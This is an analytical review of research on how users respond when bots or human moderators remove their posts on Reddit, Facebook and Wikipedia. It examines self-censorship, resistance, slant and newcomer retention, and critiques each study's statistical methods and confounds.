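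The difference is small, and the median is near zero in all three groups, so a minority of repeat offenders must account for it. It also disappears once the researchers hold the type of violation and the wording constant (p = 0.80 for bots against personal accounts). The theories of intention and impersonal enforcement both predict that bots will meet the least resistance, but the study provides no evidence of that. It found that users post more after a bot's notice, but not that they break fewer rules.

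Bots' slightly higher average might not involve defiance. Someone with a day-old account may try to post three times in an afternoon, and a script that checks account age will remove all three posts. A human moderator might do the same, but would have to be online to do it.

### More serious violations

Users' reactions also varied with the type of violation. After formatting violations, average compliance was 0.878 and average self-censorship was 0.081. After harmful or illegal content, compliance was lower, at 0.765, and self-censorship was higher, at 0.145. Average resistance was also highest for harmful content, at 0.097. The averages for spam and for breaches of a subreddit's rules on scope fell in between and were similar to each other.

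The gap between bots and people was modest for formatting removals and much wider for harmful content. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the enforcer's identity matters more when more is at stake for the user, and they connect this to the HAII-TIME framework's account of cues. Their reading is plausible because a photographer who left the lens model out of a title probably doesn't care whether a bot or a person removed the post, but an accusation of abuse may hurt more from a person than from a filter.

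Bans could produce the same pattern. A moderator who removes a harmful post may also ban the user who wrote it, and a banned user posts less regardless of how they feel. Moderators have less reason to ban someone for a title that breaks the rules.

The "harmful or illegal content" category also varies widely, covering malicious posts, copyright infringement, sexting and sexual content involving minors. Bots and people may handle quite different offences within it, which would partly explain the wider gap. The evidence for an effect of severity is also weaker than the raw averages suggest. In regressions that control for the enforcer and the wording, and allow for similarities between related notices, harmful content no longer differs significantly from account issues in self-censorship (p = 0.17) or compliance (p = 0.25).

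### How the notices were worded

If bots write differently from people, wording could explain some of the gap between them. The researchers measured wording with LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as "social", "cause" and "negate". They combined categories that tend to occur together into 32 components, labeled each one, and estimated how the components related to users' scores, holding the enforcer and the type of violation constant.

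Positive and warm notices were associated with less resistance. The coefficients were −0.443 for "Descriptive Positive Framing", −0.295 for language about achievement and −0.190 for "Warm Social Tone". Notices that explained causes were also associated with less resistance (−0.226), although users who received them censored themselves slightly more (0.049). Longer notices (0.271) and conversational ones (0.313) were associated with more resistance.

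In Zhou and colleagues' appendix, prohibitions such as "no prices in titles" are associated with less resistance (−0.151) and more self-censorship (0.065), meaning that recipients broke fewer rules afterwards and also posted less. The lower resistance is surprising because Pavey's work implies that prohibitions should provoke more reactance than positive instructions do. It also contradicts the paper's own discussion, which lists negation-heavy prohibitions among the features associated with greater resistance. The drop in both rule-breaking and posting could be a quiet form of reactance, or people may simply have been careful.

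The component labels are the researchers' interpretations, and some are more convincing than others. Among the broader components, "Community-Scale Numerical Reference" had the largest positive coefficient for resistance (0.443). The researchers interpret it as an appeal to the size of the community, but it mainly reflects numbers and social words appearing in the same notice. On Reddit, a number could just as easily be the karma a user needs before posting, and users with too little will keep losing posts until they have enough.

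The researchers also tested whether the effect of wording depends on the type of violation. They ran 480 tests, covering 32 components, five comparisons between types of violation and three outcomes. About 24 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the share of false positives, and 33 results remained significant.

In one result that held up, notices with many connecting words, such as "because" or "and", were associated with more resistance for account issues (coefficient 0.34) but less for formatting violations (−0.22). Such notices tend to set out a chain of reasoning, so this fits Sankaran's finding that an explanation helps when it bears on what the user does next.

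Phrases about time, such as "at this time", show a similar split. They were associated with less self-censorship when the problem was the account, and with more when it was formatting, scope or spam. A user with a new account can read the phrase as a promise that waiting will help, while a user who chose the wrong subject may just find it vague.

For harmful content, exclamation marks combined with prosocial words went with much lower resistance (−1.05, against −0.32 for account issues). This result supports the researchers' advice to use prosocial messages for serious violations. Their advice to keep those messages short has weaker support. They report that longer messages increase resistance especially strongly for harmful content, but this difference is not significant after the correction, while the one for low-quality content is. They also report a "warmth paradox", in which addressing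 the user directly and positively backfires after serious violations. After the correction, this effect is significant for breaches of scope but not for harmful content or spam.

The study's 480 tests all pair the wording with the type of violation and never with the enforcer, so they can't show whether a friendly sentence works better under a moderator's name than under a bot's.

### Impersonality, good and bad

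Zhou and colleagues call their main explanation the "impersonality advantage". They suggest that when a notice comes from a bot, users take it as the routine application of a rule rather than someone's judgement of them. The removal then feels less threatening, so users have less reason to resist or withdraw. This explanation resembles Gouldner's account of the factory but makes a stronger claim about feelings.

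Self-censorship was highest among users who received notices from team accounts, which are impersonal like bots. The researchers propose "institutional depersonalization" as the explanation. In their account, users can't see a person behind a team account, but they don't consider it as neutral as a bot either. Appealing then seems pointless, and users withdraw because they feel they have no influence.

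The two explanations are hard to reconcile. The first depends on the agency users attribute to the sender. They see no intention behind a bot, so they take less offence. The second depends on users' own sense of agency, which suffers when they have nobody to argue with. But users can't argue with a bot either. If this drives away users who receive notices from team accounts, it should also drive away some who receive them from bots, unless people expect so little from a bot that they don't miss the chance to argue.

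The effect that the explanation for team accounts addresses is also smaller than the explanation's prominence suggests. The difference in self-censorship between team and personal accounts is 0.013, about a sixth of the difference between personal accounts and bots. In the regressions, the confidence intervals for team and personal accounts overlap considerably, so it is uncertain which ranks higher. Team accounts do look worse on compliance.

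The researchers acknowledge that they observed behaviour, not perceptions. They did not measure anger or perceived threat, fairness or control, and they don't know whether users noticed the name on the notice. Both explanations are reasonable guesses about what users thought or felt between two counts of posts, but they would need separate evidence even if the name had certainly caused the difference.

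### Newcomers

Bots and people send removal notices about different things, and account issues make up a much larger share of bots' notices than of people's.

| Share of each enforcer's notices | Bot | Team account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account issues | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Formatting or structure | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Rule or scope violations | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Content quality | 5% | 17% | 16% |
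| Spam or scams | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

(The shares leave out other reasons and so don't add up to 100%.)

Users with new accounts have had little time to post, and those with very little karma have often posted little, so they cannot easily get a high self-censorship score. A user who posts once after the removal needs at least six earlier posts to score above 0.5. Someone with five earlier posts, or six counting the removed one, who then posts only once has cut their posting by 83% but still scores 0.48. Bots that mostly remove newcomers' posts would therefore have low average scores even if the removals infuriated those users.

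Zhou and colleagues report a difference in medians of 0.094 between bots and team accounts. A single earlier post can change a user's score by the same amount. A user who posts once after a removal scores 0.065 with no earlier posts and 0.159 with one. Other pairs of users could produce the same difference, so this doesn't prove that the typical users had these histories.

The self-censorship scores also suggest that the bots' users were unusual. Across Reddit as a whole, the study's monthly log ratios have an average of almost exactly zero and a standard deviation of 1.023. If these changes roughly follow a bell curve, the same formula would give ordinary users an average score of about 0.12 in an ordinary month. The average after a formatting violation was 0.081. Many of the users who broke formatting rules may have been new to Reddit, with little earlier activity to cut back. That is a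 simpler explanation than reading the scores literally, which would mean that people who had just lost a post over its format were less likely to cut back than ordinary users.

Zhou and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They find the bots' advantage within every type of violation, so it isn't just a result of bots handling more account issues. The differences between types are also too small to explain the whole gap, which is 0.085. Average self-censorship ranges from 0.081 to 0.145 across the types, so even if bots dealt only with formatting and team accounts only with harmful content, the mix of violations would explain a gap of only 0.064.

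But comparing users within a type of violation controls for the type, not for the users' histories. In the photography subreddit, one person may leave the lens model out of a title because they are posting for the first time and don't know it is required, while another may have posted there for years and be tired of the requirement. If AutoModerator catches the first and a moderator deals with the second, the bot will get better results on formatting violations, again because of which users it dealt with.

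The regressions have the same limitation. They include the enforcer, the reason for the removal and the wording, but not the user's earlier posts, the age of the account or the individual subreddit. For an account-issue notice with average wording, their coefficients imply self-censorship scores of about 0.09 after a bot, 0.13 after a personal account and 0.14 after a team account. The bots' advantage in self-censorship is 0.042 over personal accounts and 0.054 over team accounts, roughly 40% smaller than in the raw averages. Their advantage in compliance is larger than in the raw averages, at 0.067 and 0.111, so the controls don't eliminate the difference.

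A more convincing test would compare users with the same number of earlier posts who broke the same rule in the same subreddit. The researchers already count earlier posts to calculate the log ratio, so they could do some of this with their existing data. Subreddits that switched from personal accounts to a team account but kept the same rules and notices would be even more useful. Zhou and colleagues call their study a quasi-natural experiment, which usually means that an outside event determines who gets which treatment. In this study, the treatment depended partly on what users posted, where they posted it and how long they had been on Reddit.

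### Users who never posted again

The log ratio has no value for a user with no later posts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The researchers add 1 only to the earlier count and do not explain, in the main text or the appendix, how they handled users who stopped posting.

The researchers most likely excluded users who stopped posting. The alternative was to give them the highest possible score, 1, which the sigmoid approaches as posting falls towards zero. In that case, the average of 0.081 after formatting violations would mean that at most 8% of users had stopped, and then only if everybody else scored zero. If everybody else carried on posting at the same rate, the figure would be below 2%. That is hard to believe on a site where people open accounts to ask one question. The Reddit-wide average of the log ratio is also a finite number close to zero, which would be impossible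 if the calculation included people who had stopped.

If so, the study measures withdrawal but excludes everyone who withdrew completely. This could distort the comparison in either direction, but newcomers are the obvious concern because they have the least reason to stay. Suppose bots send notices to 100 newcomers, of whom 60 never post again and 40 post as much as before. Moderators send notices to 100 regulars, of whom 10 leave and 90 post half as often. If the users who left are excluded, the average self-censorship score is 0.07 for the bots and 0.16 for the moderators. The bots appear to do better, by about the same margin as in the real data, even though six times as many users left after a bot's notice.

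## Removed posts and comments in earlier studies of Reddit and Facebook

Before Zhou and colleagues, other researchers had compared bots with human moderators on Reddit. They found that explanations from people were not significantly better than explanations from bots at preventing later removals. Two other teams had tested whether removals change behaviour at all. One used the delay before human moderators act on Reddit, and the other used the cut-off score at which Facebook's software deletes a comment. These designs give better evidence of cause and effect, but each involves only one kind of enforcer.

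### Explanations from people and from bots

Reddit moderators can remove a post without telling its author, and most communities did so at the time of *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019). Moderators can explain a removal, either themselves or through AutoModerator, by commenting under the post, sending a private message, or attaching a short tag called a flair.

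Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined whether explanations for removing posts affect what users do next. They took a sample of 32 million posts and sorted the explanations with topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. The explanations often taught users about the community's norms. They then used regressions to relate explanations to how much users posted later and whether those posts were also removed.

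Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from people did not lower these odds significantly more than explanations from bots, according to the paper's abstract, which a forum user quotes in the thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*. Another user in the thread concluded that forums should give people reasons they can act on, even if moderators pick them from a list of stock explanations. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) describes the benefit as better posting in the community where the user received the explanation.

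The result is evidence against the idea that users need to hear from a person to learn a rule. It doesn't show that people and bots do equally well, and bots could still do better. Only removed posts with an explanation are relevant to this comparison. They are a fraction of the 32 million posts in the sample, so the comparison is less able to detect a difference than the total suggests.

Nobody assigned the explanations at random. A busy volunteer may save them for users who seem sincere, and those users are more likely to improve anyway. That would make human moderators' explanations look more effective than they are. But human moderators also handle more of the disputes, which would make their explanations look less effective. It is hard to know which bias is larger.

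The later finding of a bot advantage doesn't contradict this one, and the two studies largely agree on repeated rule-breaking. Zhou and colleagues' clearest result was that users kept up their posting better after a bot's notice, whereas the earlier comparison concerned later removals. Suppose one user makes 20 posts after a bot's notice and two are removed, while another makes ten after a moderator's notice and one is removed. Both have a tenth of their posts removed, but the second user posts half as much.

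### A survey of users who had just lost a post

The companion study by Jhaver and colleagues surveyed the opinions of Reddit users whose posts had been removed. The researchers' script picked a subreddit at random, took its newest post if it was less than 12 hours old, and repeated this until it had 10,000 posts. After three hours, the script checked which posts moderators had removed and sent the users who had submitted them a link to the survey. The researchers ran this process for seven days. About 8% of the users they contacted replied, and 907 responses were usable.

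Only 18% of these users accepted that the removal was appropriate, while 37% didn't understand why it had happened and 29% expressed some frustration. One wrote, "I feel sad that my effort in making that post was for nothing." Their median account was more than a year old and had made 35 posts, so unfamiliarity with Reddit can't fully explain these reactions.

Users who had read the subreddit's rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post there again. They gave these answers within hours of the removal, and the survey did not measure whether they later posted.

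Some respondents first learned of the removal from the survey invitation, because users can still see their removed posts on their profile pages. Users who weren't notified formed their own theories about how moderation worked, which reinforced their negative attitudes. The enforcer's name can't have caused these users' first reaction, because they didn't see one.

Survey respondents who had received an explanation could also say whether they thought a human or a bot had sent it, or that they were unsure. This is a closer measure of attribution than classifying usernames, because it records what users believed. However, the main findings concern whether users received an explanation, not who they thought had sent it.

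The sampling probably missed some of the bot removals that annoy people most. The researchers waited three hours, partly to give moderators time to reverse mistakes by automated tools, so a user whose harmless post was removed by a keyword filter and restored two hours later would not have received an invitation. Picking subreddits at random also gave small communities the same chance of selection as large ones, where AutoModerator makes most of its removals.

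### The delay before a moderator acts

Users may behave better after a removal for unrelated reasons. Someone who insults a stranger at the height of an argument will probably be calmer an hour later, whether or not a moderator steps in. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of the removal from the effect of cooling off.

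One earlier study examined ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to try to change their minds. Between January 2015 and March 2018, its moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand, for reasons ranging from hostility to lack of substance. A moderator usually replied to the removed comment from a personal account, giving the reason and explaining how to appeal. Each removal also counted as a formal warning, and a third within six months led to a temporary ban.

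The researchers began with a standard method, interrupted time-series analysis. They compared each user's ten comments before the offending one with the ten after its removal, using the model

y(i) = β₀ + β₁i + β₂x(i) + β₃(i · x(i)),

where y is some feature of the user's i-th comment, such as whether moderators removed it, and x is 0 before the interruption and 1 after it. The coefficient β₁ captures the existing trend, β₂ a sudden jump, and β₃ a change in the trend.

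This method showed improvements in almost every outcome. Users broke fewer rules and swore less, and their comments became longer and more frequent. They also won more "deltas", the award for changing the original poster's mind. But the model treats the offence and its removal as a single interruption, so it can't show which of them caused the change. Users' rule-breaking had also been rising beforehand, and it may have peaked and fallen without moderation.

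The researchers' second method, which they call delayed feedback, relies on human moderators being slow to remove comments. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting after they had broken the rule but before their comment was removed.

Suppose Anna and Ben each post an insult, and moderators remove Anna's after two hours and Ben's after two hours and ten minutes. The researchers compare Anna's last comment before the two-hour mark with her first one after it. They then do the same for Ben, using a comment he made in the ten minutes before his own removal. Both have had two hours to calm down, but only Anna has lost a comment. The effect of the removal is

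(Anna after − Anna before) − (Ben after − Ben before).

This calculation assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to how users would have behaved. The assumption would fail if moderators dealt with the angriest people first, so the researchers matched users whose delays were as close as possible. They also checked that the two groups had broken the rules at similar rates before the first group's removals.

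The analysis used 775 removals to study comments in other threads and 1,139 to study comments in the thread where the offence took place. In both settings, rule-breaking fell after the removal (p < 0.001 in other threads and p < 0.01 in the same thread), and the change differed significantly from that in the comparison group (p < 0.05). The researchers found no convincing evidence that removals caused the other improvements, which were less swearing and longer or more persuasive comments. They couldn't test the rise in commenting because the method uses only one comment from before the removal and one from after.

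The matching doesn't fix one possible weakness in the result for the same thread. When a moderator opens a thread to remove Anna's insult, they can also see any other bad comments she has already left. Anything she writes afterwards may escape notice unless a moderator returns. Ben's comments all come before the moderator's visit, so they can't escape notice this way. Anna's rule-breaking could therefore appear to fall even if her behaviour hadn't changed. This is less of a problem in other threads, which the moderator may not have been reading, so the result there is more convincing.

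Even so, the finding applies only to fairly active users who stayed. People who lost a comment were somewhat more likely than other members to leave ChangeMyView, even after the researchers accounted for members' earlier posting. The method can't show whether the removal drove them away, or rule out that some returned under another name.

### Either side of a threshold

The delayed-feedback method can't be used to study software that acts immediately. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) instead used the score thresholds at which Facebook's software acts on comments. The software gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break a rule. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns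 the author.

A comment just above the second threshold is much like one just below it. If their authors then behave differently, the deletion is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. On Facebook the discontinuity was "fuzzy", because the score didn't settle every case. User reports could lead to the deletion of a comment below the threshold, and other systems could save one above it. The researchers corrected for this by calculating

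effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold / jump in the probability of deletion at the threshold.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, and that users just above it later commit 0.05 fewer violations on average than users just below it. If the deletions account for the whole difference, each one prevented an average of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 violations. This estimate applies to borderline comments whose deletion depended on crossing the threshold, and may not hold for blatant threats.

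The study covered 412 million public comments by American adults in the summer of 2022 and looked at one policy, Facebook's ban on violence and incitement. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. The researchers counted "interventions", the times Facebook later hid or deleted something by the same user. The effects of a deletion on people with no recent violations are listed below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

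| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in later interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
| 28 | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

Users just below the threshold averaged about 13 comments and 0.23 interventions in the following week. A deletion therefore cut commenting by about a third and interventions by about half.

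Much of the first week's improvement came from users commenting less. Users just below the threshold received about 1.8 interventions per 100 comments, so making 4.55 fewer comments would prevent about 0.08 interventions, roughly two-thirds of the total effect. The remaining third would reflect better behaviour per comment. This calculation is rough, but it shows why researchers need to check whether violations fell because users were less active.

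Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users resumed commenting but kept to the rules. The estimates are consistent with this, but the evidence that users resumed commenting is weak. After 28 days, the interval for comments runs from a loss of ten to a gain of six, so users may never have made up the comments they lost in the first week.

The deterrent effect also seems to weaken over time. The figures in the table are cumulative from the deletion, so an effect that stayed at its first-week strength would have reached about −0.47 interventions after 28 days. The 28-day estimate is −0.192, and its interval excludes −0.47. The four periods cover different numbers of users, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but most of the benefit appears to come early.

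Repeat offenders had their comment removed and could not post for a day. They too had fewer interventions afterwards, 0.277 fewer over 28 days, but their posting volume did not change significantly in any period.

Deletions also affected other people in the conversation. In threads with no more than 20 comments when the software acted, a deletion led to 13.16 fewer later comments and 0.946 fewer interventions. Among people other than the deleted comment's author, the reductions were 7.41 and 0.876. In longer threads, the researchers found no significant effect.

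Attribution can't explain this result, because Facebook showed the other participants no sign that it had deleted anything. They most likely behaved better because they never saw the provocation. This is a benefit of removing a comment quickly, whether a person or software removes it.

Hiding comments had no significant effect on anyone's behaviour. Users could still find a hidden comment if they looked for it, and only deletions came with a warning, so the warning may account for much of the effect of deletion. But the researchers measured the effect of hiding at a lower threshold, where the comments were milder, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to the warning alone.

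### Why the two results don't give a bot effect

Srinivasan and colleagues studied removals by human moderators on Reddit, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied automated removals on Facebook. Both found that removals reduce rule-breaking. The Facebook researchers suggest that automated moderation by a platform may have the same effects as manual moderation by a community. The difference between the two results doesn't show which works better, because the studies also differ in almost every other way.

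| | ChangeMyView | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Volunteer moderators | A classifier |
| Offence | Hostility, lack of substance and other breaches of the subreddit's rules | Violence and incitement |
| What the user received | Usually a moderator's reply with a reason and a way to appeal | A warning, plus a one-day suspension for repeat offenders |
| Comparison | A similar comment that moderators hadn't removed yet | A similar comment, usually hidden |
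| Behaviour measured | Whether moderators removed the user's next comment | Interventions and comments over 7 to 28 days |

On ChangeMyView, the researchers estimated H − N, where H is users' behaviour after a human removal and N is their behaviour while the comment is still up. On Facebook, they estimated M − D, where M is behaviour after a deletion by the machine and D is behaviour after the platform has merely hidden a comment. Subtracting the first from the second gives

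(M − D) − (H − N) = (M − H) + (N − D).

Even if the users, offences and measures were identical, this would equal the difference between machine and human enforcement only if hiding a comment had the same effect as leaving it alone. Hiding had no significant effect, which makes that assumption more plausible, but this result comes from the lower threshold.

The subtraction would still not measure the effect of attribution, because a Facebook user who received a warning may have guessed that software was responsible or pictured an employee reading the comment. To measure that effect with the Facebook design, researchers would have to send the same warning to users just above the threshold, under sender names chosen at random.

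What counts as human moderation also depends on how much of the work bots already do. ChangeMyView's moderators made every removal in the study by hand, even when a comment contained only a link. Another subreddit might leave such comments to AutoModerator.

*Bottom-up systems at scale* provides some evidence that human moderation increases faster than community size, while bots' comments increase roughly in proportion to it. The number of removed comments grew with an exponent of 1.163, so a community twice the size would have about 2.24 times as many. For removed posts the exponent was 1.053, which is not significantly different from 1, or simple proportion. The researchers suggest that comments need more attention because threads can escalate into arguments and attacks. This difference between comments and posts makes it risky to apply the ChangeMyView and Facebook results, which are about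 comments, to somebody whose post about a lens disappears.

### Later posts in 40 subreddits

*Balancing Acts*, the more recent study by Liangfei Qiu and a co-author that Alsup describes, covers more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. According to the UF Warrington College of Business, where Qiu is a professor, users whose posts were removed tended to break fewer rules afterwards and to write better posts, judged partly by upvotes. The effects were stronger when users received explanations.

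These findings combine removals by bots and by people, so they don't show whether users learn more from one or the other. They are consistent with the earlier evidence that explanations help. Qiu says bans often provoke resentment and defiance, and suggests that removals may teach users more than bans because users whose posts are removed can keep posting.

The improvement in quality should be interpreted more cautiously than the fall in violations. On ChangeMyView, users' comments received better scores after a removal, but the delayed-feedback comparison didn't confirm that the removal was responsible. Upvotes can also rise because users become more careful about what they post. For example, a photographer whose post asking about lens prices was removed might post only sunset photos and get more upvotes, without ever learning what to pay for the lens.

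## Wikipedia bots that revert edits

Wikipedia stores every version of every article, so researchers can study what and how much people write after a bot undoes an edit. In articles on American politics, contributors wrote more slanted text after bots moderated content they followed. Older research links automated tools to the loss of new editors. Both findings are observational, and neither shows how people would have reacted if a human had made the same decision.

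### How a revert works

Reverting an edit means undoing it by restoring an earlier version of the article. Researchers usually count "identity reverts", in which the restored text exactly matches an earlier version. According to *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else* (2019), 35.2% of article edits by first-time editors were reverted, compared with 5.5% of those by registered editors.

ClueBot NG, the busiest of Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots, uses a neural network to detect vandalism, such as an insult inserted into a senator's article, and restores the previous version. It also leaves a warning on the editor's talk page, where other users can write to them. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) report in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that the bot made more than 40,000 reverts a month, with a median delay of five seconds. The article's history shows the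 bot's name next to each revert.

People revert edits too, by hand or with tools such as Huggle, which queues suspicious edits for a person to reject with one click. Huggle then posts a ready-made warning. Each further warning is sterner, and the last threatens a block. The revert appears under the person's username, although software found the edit and supplied the warning text. *Etiquette in Wikipedia* (Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk, 2012) estimates that bots and tools like Huggle sent about 80% of all first warnings. Studies that group bots with these tools reveal little about attribution, because an editor sees a bot's name in one case and a person's in the other.

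### Measuring slant

In *Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions*, Gu, Yin and Rai (2026) examined more than 70,000 articles on US politics. Between January 2001 and April 2010, 2.89 million contributors produced 17 million versions of these articles. Contributors tended to write more slanted text when bots moderated content within their "domain of attention". This could include cases where a bot removed somebody else's words from an article the contributor followed, so some of these contributors may have been onlookers.

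Researchers can measure slant from word choice. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro developed the best-known method in 2010 to study newspapers. *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) examined slant in Wikipedia's political articles. Gu and colleagues cite both lines of work and probably measure slant in much the same way.

The method starts with phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other. Republicans tend to speak of the "death tax" and Democrats of the "estate tax". For each phrase p, the researchers fit a line

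f = a + b·y,

where f is how often a politician uses the phrase relative to the others, and y is the politician's ideology. The slope b shows how strongly the phrase signals a party. The slant of a text is then the ideology that best fits its own mix of phrases:

slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²,

with the sums running over all the phrases.

In an example with invented numbers, ideology runs from −1 for the most Democratic politicians to +1 for the most Republican, and there are only two phrases. Each has an a of 0.5, and b is 0.4 for "death tax" and −0.4 for "estate tax". An article that uses "death tax" in seven of ten mentions has a slant of (0.08 + 0.08) / 0.32 = 0.5. If a contributor changes two of the seven to "estate tax", the slant falls to zero. Comparing an article's slant before and after an edit therefore shows the direction and size of the change.

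A score like this can't distinguish advocacy from quotation, because adding a senator's remark about the "death tax" raises it as much as adopting the phrase. The score also misses slant that uses none of the listed phrases, such as leaving out an embarrassing vote.

### Is it reactance?

Gu and colleagues treat bot moderation as a threat to contributors' freedom to create content. On this view, contributors who respond with more slanted text are asserting that freedom. They didn't observe anger or negative thoughts in contributors, so the case for reactance depends on whether the response is strongest where Brehm's theory predicts. The response mostly fits the predicted patterns, but each pattern also has a more ordinary explanation.

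| Circumstance | Rise in slant | Explanation from reactance | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is outside the contributor's domain of attention | Weaker | The contributor cares less about the freedom | The contributor has less to add on these subjects |
| The contributor has a stronger political bias | Stronger | Political expression matters more to them | Partisans become more slanted during any dispute |
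| Bots moderate repeatedly | Stronger | Each intervention adds to the threat | Persistent partisans attract more interventions |
| The contributor has more experience of sensitive topics | Weaker | Moderation seems less threatening | Experienced contributors have learned neutral wording |

The result for repeated moderation is the most relevant to how platforms design enforcement. If bots' warnings become sterner each time, as Huggle's do, then users who are moderated more often also receive harsher messages. A bot that sent the same mild message every time might not have this effect.

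The paper's abstract gives the direction of these associations but not their size, and in a sample this large they could be tiny. The abstract also doesn't mention any comparison with reverts by people. Without one, the study can show reactance to bots, but not whether reverts by people would provoke more or less of it.

The finding is also compatible with the low self-censorship that Zhou and colleagues found after bots' notices on Reddit, since editors who return to an article angry and add more partisan text are not posting less.

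Selection is a bigger worry, because bots don't intervene at random and political news can cause both the intervention and the slant. *Editorial governance under pressure*, a study of US politicians' pages during the 2024 election, found that edit volume and the risk of a revert both rose sharply around major political events. A contributor furious about a scandal may trigger a bot revert on Monday and write something worse on Tuesday because the scandal has grown.

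People who quit can also distort the result. Suppose a bot reverts edits by ten contributors, five with a slant of 0.1 and five with a slant of 0.5. If four contributors with a slant of 0.1 leave and nobody changes how they write, the average slant rises from 0.3 to 0.43. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each contributor only with their own earlier edits, but that wouldn't account for the scandal.

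Researchers could run a cleaner test on bots that revert edits above a set score by applying the threshold design that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used on Facebook.

The bots in the data are also old. Halfaker and colleagues date the first vandal-fighting bot to 2006, when an administrator called Tawker wrote a simple text matcher to stop people adding the cartoon character Squidward to articles. Wikipedia therefore had no bots of this kind for about five of the nine years in the study, and ClueBot NG arrived only in 2011, after the data end. Wikipedia's newer Automoderator uses machine learning to estimate how likely an edit is to need reverting. According to a notice on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work, communities could use a second model from November 2025, which the developers expected to revert more edits with fewer false positives. Fewer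 mistaken reverts should give contributors less reason to be angry, but they may also take a revert more personally when the software appears to have assessed their writing than when it has only matched a forbidden word.

### Newcomers who didn't come back

More slanted writing is a reaction of editors who stay, but Wikipedians have worried more about editors who leave. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined, mainly because fewer newcomers stayed. Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether reverts, and the tools people used to make them, contributed to the decline.

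Newcomers might have been leaving because more of them were vandals. To check, Halfaker and colleagues sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and had volunteers judge their first edits without knowing the date. The volunteers sorted newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who meant well but weren't productive, and people who made valuable contributions. The researchers called the last two groups "desirable". Newcomers "survived" if they edited again between two and six months after their first editing session.

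The share of newcomers who were desirable held fairly steady from 2006, so an increase in vandals can't explain the decline. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and their survival rate fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Reverts of newcomers rose as survival fell, but the rise in reverts is too small to explain most of the fall in survival. The share of newcomers with a revert rose by 12.1 percentage points. Even if every extra revert drove away someone who otherwise had a 25.6% chance of surviving, survival would have fallen by only about 3 points, but it fell by nearly 14. Deleted articles and reverts in later sessions could explain some of the rest, and the regressions also show survival falling over the years for reasons unrelated to first-session rejection. The percentages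 are uncertain because each comes from only about 80 people.

The evidence linking rejection to leaving is still strong. Desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session were less likely to keep editing, even after the researchers accounted for the year and the number of edits in that session. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill later used data from hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia to reproduce the findings they could test.

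### Reverts by hand and with tools

To separate the effect of using a tool from the effect of being reverted, Halfaker and colleagues put two variables in the same regression. One recorded whether any of a newcomer's first-session edits were reverted, and the other recorded whether someone used an "algorithmic tool" to revert them. The second coefficient therefore measures how much worse survival was after a revert made with a tool than after one made by hand. The figures below are the coefficients converted into odds, with newcomers who had no reverts set at 1.

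| First editing session | Odds of survival, all newcomers | Odds of survival, desirable newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| No revert | 1 | 1 |
| Revert by hand | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Revert with a bot or tool | 0.26 | 0.07 |

If 20% of desirable newcomers would normally survive, these odds imply that 13% would survive after a revert by hand and about 2% after a revert with a tool.

The second figure is much less reliable than it looks. The coefficient for tools among desirable newcomers is −2.16, with a standard error of 1.086 (p = 0.047). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% to a 99% reduction in the odds of survival, compared with a revert by hand. A standard error that large suggests that very few desirable newcomers reverted with tools survived, perhaps only one, so a couple more survivors could have erased the result. The estimate for all newcomers is far more precise, but that sample includes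 vandals, whom bots catch most easily and who probably never planned to stay.

Halfaker and colleagues also note that most tool-based rejections in this analysis came from programs such as Huggle, in which a person makes the decision, rather than from bots. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) and some other later works blame vandal-fighting bots for the harm to newcomers, but the 2012 regression doesn't measure the bots' effect separately. Many of the newcomers it counts would have seen a human editor's name on the revert.

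Whether editors reply to newcomers may matter more than whether a revert is automated. Wikipedia's customs encourage people to discuss a revert on the article's talk page, so the researchers checked how often experienced editors replied when a newcomer tried. Those who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. The average was 53% for Twinkle, which adds revert buttons to the ordinary web page, but only 7% for Huggle. Both tools rely on human judgement, yet their reply rates differ far more from each other than Twinkle's does from the rate for reverts by hand.

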